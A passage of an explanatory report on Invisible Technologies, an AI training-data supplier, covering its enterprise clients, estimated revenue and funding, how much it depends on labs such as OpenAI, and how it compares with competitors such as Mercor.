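The page's account clearly resembles Pedraza's story about OpenAI. Both involve a chatbot that hallucinated, an urgent request and a public launch. But identifying the client as OpenAI would be an inference, because the page has no date and other developers were also trying to build reliable chatbots. If the client was OpenAI, Invisible would be claiming to have brought ChatGPT's release forward by six months, which OpenAI has never said. That figure depends on an earlier schedule that only the client and Invisible have seen.

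### Enterprise clients

Invisible's work for ordinary businesses is more varied, and the company describes some of it in more detail than its work for Microsoft or AWS. Most of what follows comes from Invisible's funding release.

Invisible organised and combined company data for Swiss Gear, a luggage brand, to help it forecast demand better. It also took part in an exercise for the US Navy involving unmanned underwater vehicles, alongside Vatn Systems and the defence contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC). Invisible provided automated analysis of how the vehicles and their sensors performed.

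The Charlotte Hornets, a professional basketball team, used Invisible's computer vision models, which extract information from images, to check their analysis of players before the 2025 draft. This is the best-supported enterprise case. Patrick Harrel, the team's vice president of basketball insights and analysis, says in the release that the data "played a key role" and that the team wants to continue. He does not say whether the data changed any picks.

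Invisible also says it streamlined a data integration process for Nasdaq, which cut the time to bring on new customers and saved 10,000 developer hours, or about five years of work for one full-time programmer. The figure appears on the page of Fitzpatrick's announcement without a statement from Nasdaq or an explanation of how it was calculated.

Fitzpatrick also names American Family Insurance as a client but does not describe the work. The same page mentions an unnamed customer, which seems to be an insurer, for whom Invisible automated invoices, tax forms and claim approval letters. The collection of case studies includes an anonymous "National Insurance Company" with faster claim approvals, but neither text connects the work to American Family.

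## How far Invisible and its clients depend on each other

Invisible has a practical reason to seek customers such as insurers and basketball teams, because a supplier to AI developers can lose a lot of revenue when one client changes its plans. The size of that risk depends on how much of Invisible's revenue comes from its largest clients. The company does not publish that share, but its other figures narrow the range.

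### Revenue and funding

Invisible Technologies reported revenue of $134 million for 2024, more than double the year before. The only figures for earlier years are estimates by the research firm Sacra, given in Asplund's note and the company profile *Invisible*, and those that can be calculated from growth rates.

| Period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $3.75 million | Estimate by Asplund |
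| 2021 | About $8.5 million | Calculated from Invisible's place in a Deloitte ranking |
| 2023 | $60 million | Estimate by Sacra |
| 2024 | $134 million | Invisible Technologies |
| Late 2025 | $200 million a year | Run rate in a podcast description |

Invisible Technologies says its revenue grew 1,473% between 2021 and 2024, the period covered by Deloitte's 2025 ranking of fast-growing technology companies. With 2024 revenue of $134 million, that implies about $8.5 million for 2021, more than twice Sacra's estimate. Pedraza told Pioneers of AI that the company became profitable in 2021 at a rate of $11 million a year, which fits the higher figure better. Sacra's other estimates for Invisible may be off too.

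The $200 million comes from 20VC's *Who Wins the Data Labelling Race & Why AI Needs Forward-Deployed Engineers* (2025), a podcast interview with Fitzpatrick. Its description credits him with having "hit the $200M ARR milestone". ARR normally means annual recurring revenue, which is income from continuing contracts over a short period, scaled up to a year. Much of Invisible's work for the labs comes in short projects that may not recur, so the figure reflects the rate of income at one point, not the company's total for 2025. The notes to a May 2026 interview, AI and the Future of Work's *From AI Hype to Real Deployment*, still give $134 million. Invisible does not appear to have published its full-year revenue for 2025.

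AI developers together probably provided well over half of Invisible's revenue in 2024. Pedraza says the work for OpenAI began in 2022, when Invisible was still small. If Invisible's revenue in 2021 was $8.5 million, its business outside AI training would have had to grow almost eightfold by 2024 to make up half of that year's revenue. Sacra also attributes the recent growth mainly to contracts for human feedback.

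Invisible raised $100 million in September 2025, in a round led by the investment firm Vanara Capital. People familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that it valued the company at more than $2 billion. Invisible had given its valuation in early 2024 as $500 million. That was about eight times the previous year's sales, based on Sacra's estimate of 2023 revenue, while the 2025 valuation was about fifteen times the previous year's sales.

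Taking so much outside money was a change for Invisible. Pedraza said it had raised only $7 million before it became profitable, and had later borrowed money to buy out some investors so that the team would own more of the company. By 2025 he thought it needed capital to "strengthen our moat", meaning its protection against competitors. The September round brought total funding to $144 million. Fitzpatrick's profile on the World Economic Forum site says he has raised $130 million since he joined, but does not explain the extra $30 million.

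### Why OpenAI's share is unknown

The only public clue to the size of a single client is Pedraza's 2024 statement that more than 1,000 of Invisible's 5,000 trainers served OpenAI. That is about a fifth of the workforce, but it could correspond to very different shares of revenue. Asplund estimates that Invisible charges AI labs $30 to $45 an hour for this kind of work. If 1,000 people had worked for OpenAI throughout 2024, for 50 weeks, the account would have been worth:

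| Average hours a week | At $30 an hour | At $45 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $15 million (11% of revenue) | $22.5 million (17%) |
| 20 | $30 million (22%) | $45 million (34%) |
| 40 | $60 million (45%) | $90 million (67%) |

Full-time work can't have been the norm across the company, because five thousand people working 40 hours a week at $30 an hour would have brought in about $300 million a year, more than twice what Invisible reported. But the trainers on OpenAI's projects may have worked longer hours than the others, or charged more because their subjects were harder. The headcount also dates from one month, and some of Invisible's business customers pay for a result instead of hours, which adds revenue without adding trainers in proportion. Any claim that OpenAI provided a fifth of Invisible's revenue is therefore a guess.

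A client that provided a fifth of Invisible's revenue would still matter a great deal. Sacra estimates that the company made about $15 million in 2024 before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Asplund puts the trainers' pay at $15 to $20 an hour, roughly half of what the labs pay. On these estimates, losing the client would cost Invisible about $27 million in sales and $13 million in gross profit, which is nearly all of those earnings. Invisible could cut other costs, and it would not have to keep paying contractors who had no work, so they would bear much of the loss, as some did in March 2023.

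### The comparison with Mercor

Outsiders know more about Mercor, a competitor, because reporters saw its financial documents. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026) reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from companies that make foundation models. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

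The 91% is the combined share of a group of customers. If five labs paid equal amounts, each would provide about 18% of Mercor's revenue, but one lab could provide half. Julia Hornstein, one of the two reporters, wrote in a column for The Information that Mercor would be at risk if any of the big AI companies switched to a rival. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the reporting.

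Invisible probably gets a smaller share of its revenue from AI developers than Mercor's 91%, since it was already importing menus for delivery companies before it trained any models. Like Invisible, Mercor plans to reduce its dependence by selling to ordinary businesses. In its fundraising material, Mercor forecasts that model makers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, which would be a large drop from 91%.

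### The move into enterprise software

Pedraza describes AI training and enterprise work as the "yin yang" of the business, because Invisible trains the models and helps companies use them. When he announced the funding, Fitzpatrick similarly wrote that Invisible would "keep advancing foundation models while translating that progress for enterprise". He later said that large organisations were starting to do what model builders had spent the past few years doing.

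The claim is plausible for some of the work. An insurer that wants a model to handle claims has to clean up its records, decide what a good answer looks like and check the results, and an AI developer does much the same. Invisible's platform has five parts for this:

- Neuron brings together a customer's data from different systems.
- Atomic maps the steps of a business process.
- The Expert Marketplace supplies people to train models and check their work.
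- Synapse is for labelling data and evaluating models.
- Axon coordinates automated agents that carry out tasks.

The Expert Marketplace and Synapse are close to what Invisible sells to the labs. The other three are more like ordinary business software, and the company has hired people to work on it. Kit Colbert, formerly chief technology officer of the software company VMware, joined in 2025, and Invisible doubled its engineering staff that year. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Invisible would use the new funding to improve the software.

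Pedraza thinks businesses need more than software. He says Silicon Valley sells companies the tools to bake a cake when they want the cake, so Invisible sends its own engineers into a customer's offices to fit the system to how people there work. Growing this way is more expensive than selling everyone the same program. On the finance podcast Run the Numbers, Varsha Udayabhanu of Invisible discussed eight-week projects, bespoke deals and prices based on the value to the customer, which are hard to set when the result is hard to measure. Enterprise revenue may therefore be less concentrated than revenue from the labs but no more predictable.

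Asplund goes further and describes a strategic pivot away from AI labs, which he says are moving towards synthetic data. Invisible later agreed, in March 2026, to buy WeCP, a company that makes technical assessments. Invisible said the purchase was meant to help it find and assess experts for AI training and to support its reinforcement learning environments (Invisible Technologies, 2026, *Invisible agrees to acquire WeCP and expand expert validation for AI training*). This suggests that Invisible was not leaving the market, since it would then have had little reason to buy a better way of recruiting for it.

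The enterprise business also relies on the labs for its reputation. Fitzpatrick tells businesses that Invisible can make AI work for them because it has trained the major models. If the labs stopped using Invisible, that argument would get weaker every year, even if enterprise customers replaced all the lost revenue. Invisible has not published how much revenue enterprise customers provide now.

### The labs' other suppliers

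Pedraza himself says that AI developers use several suppliers. He told Pioneers of AI that Invisible, Scale AI and Turing formed a kind of oligopoly, and that most model companies used them "in some combination". OpenAI's list is longer than that:

| Supplier | Reported work for OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Upwork | Contractors for WebGPT and InstructGPT |
| Surge AI | Contractors for WebGPT |
| Scale AI | Contractors for InstructGPT; OpenAI began phasing out its work with the company in 2025 |
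| Sama | Content moderation for GPT-3, according to Sacra |
| Turing | Coding examples |
| Mercor | OpenAI was among its top customers in 2026, according to The Information |
| Handshake AI | Contractors who submit documents and code from real jobs |

These companies did not all work for OpenAI at the same time, and the list is surely incomplete. Cohere, which has praised Invisible more warmly than any other client, has also been named as a client of Scale AI, Surge AI and Appen, and it has its own annotators.

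Reuters called Invisible "one of the main partners of AI companies". This is consistent with the evidence above, because a supplier can work for many labs and still provide a small part of what each one uses. "Oligopoly" is harder to defend, because Pedraza left out Surge AI and Mercor, and Asplund put Scale AI's annual revenue at $1.5 billion when Invisible's was $134 million.

Mercor's growth also shows how quickly the labs can move their spending. Asplund estimates that Mercor was taking in money at an annual rate of $50 million at the end of 2024, much less than Invisible. Eighteen months later, its takings for half a year were more than four times Invisible's revenue for all of 2024. Mercor's figure is gross, and about two thirds of it goes to contractors, but the labs were clearly willing to give a large amount of work to a company founded in 2023.

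### What could make Invisible hard to replace

Changing suppliers does disrupt a client's work. Trainers have to learn the client's instructions and pass Invisible's certification before their work is useful, and a new supplier would have to start again with new people. Much of the early data would probably go to waste, which Lambert says is usual. The new trainers may also judge differently, so a lab that replaced its trainers halfway through a project could end up with a reward model trained on two slightly different standards.

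Invisible also keeps records of its trainers' quality and speed, which help it choose people for the next project. Wojciech Galuba of Cohere praised this part of the service in a testimonial that Fitzpatrick published, saying "continuous observability" meant Cohere could trust the data. A lab can measure the quality of the work it receives but may not know which of several hundred people produced the best work, or who else was available.

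The third advantage is recruitment. Pedraza said 366,000 people had applied to Invisible in the previous year and that he thought it had hired about 1,000. Around half of its hires were referred by people already working there. For unusual subjects, recruiters search more narrowly, for example by writing to a university's physics department. The number of applicants suggests that plenty of people want the work and that the difficulty is picking the right ones. This would explain why Invisible wanted WeCP, which has a library of more than 18,000 assessments.

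A competitor could reproduce most of what Invisible provides. The trainers are contractors, and many could presumably sign up with Mercor as well. OpenAI designs and reviews the work itself, so it keeps much of the knowledge about its projects. Asplund says Invisible has multi-year contracts with several developers, but these don't necessarily guarantee any particular amount of work. Sacra thinks clients such as OpenAI or Microsoft would quickly drop a supplier whose data quality became questionable.

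Dropping Invisible would probably delay a lab's current projects by weeks or months, and the lab could prepare by trying out a replacement first. Losing a large lab could wipe out a year of Invisible's profit. Invisible therefore depends more on its large clients than they depend on it, unless it does something for a client that no competitor can do, and there is no public evidence of that.

### What remains undisclosed

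Most of the missing financial information is unavailable because Invisible is privately owned. A company listed on an American stock exchange has to publish audited accounts and report the revenue from each customer that provides at least 10% of the total, although it does not have to name the customer. It also has to file any contract on which its business substantially depends, usually with sensitive terms blacked out. Invisible is not listed, so it can choose which figures to release. Microsoft and Amazon are listed, but Invisible's entire revenue would be too small for either to report separately.

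Confidentiality agreements, like the one Business Insider's contractor had signed, probably explain most of the other gaps. No contract between Invisible and an AI developer is public, so the terms between the companies can only be inferred.

| Undisclosed matter | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Revenue for 2025, and the split between AI training and enterprise work | Private ownership |
| Revenue from each client | Private ownership for the amounts, confidentiality for the names |
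| Contract values and dates | Both |
| Whether any contract is exclusive | Mainly confidentiality |
| Which released models used Invisible's data | Confidentiality, and the labs' own secrecy about training |
| Whether OpenAI is still a client | Confidentiality, or a choice by both companies to say nothing |

Invisible has no agreement to work for only one lab, since Cohere and AI21 have confirmed that they used it. A client could still ask for narrower exclusivity, such as requiring that the people on its projects not work for competitors or that Invisible never resell a dataset. Such terms would make each client's work more separate and somewhat harder to replace.

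Even if Invisible listed on the stock market, it might not have to disclose how much of its revenue comes from OpenAI. It could report a customer that provided 10% of revenue as "Customer A", and it might not have to mention one that provided 5%.
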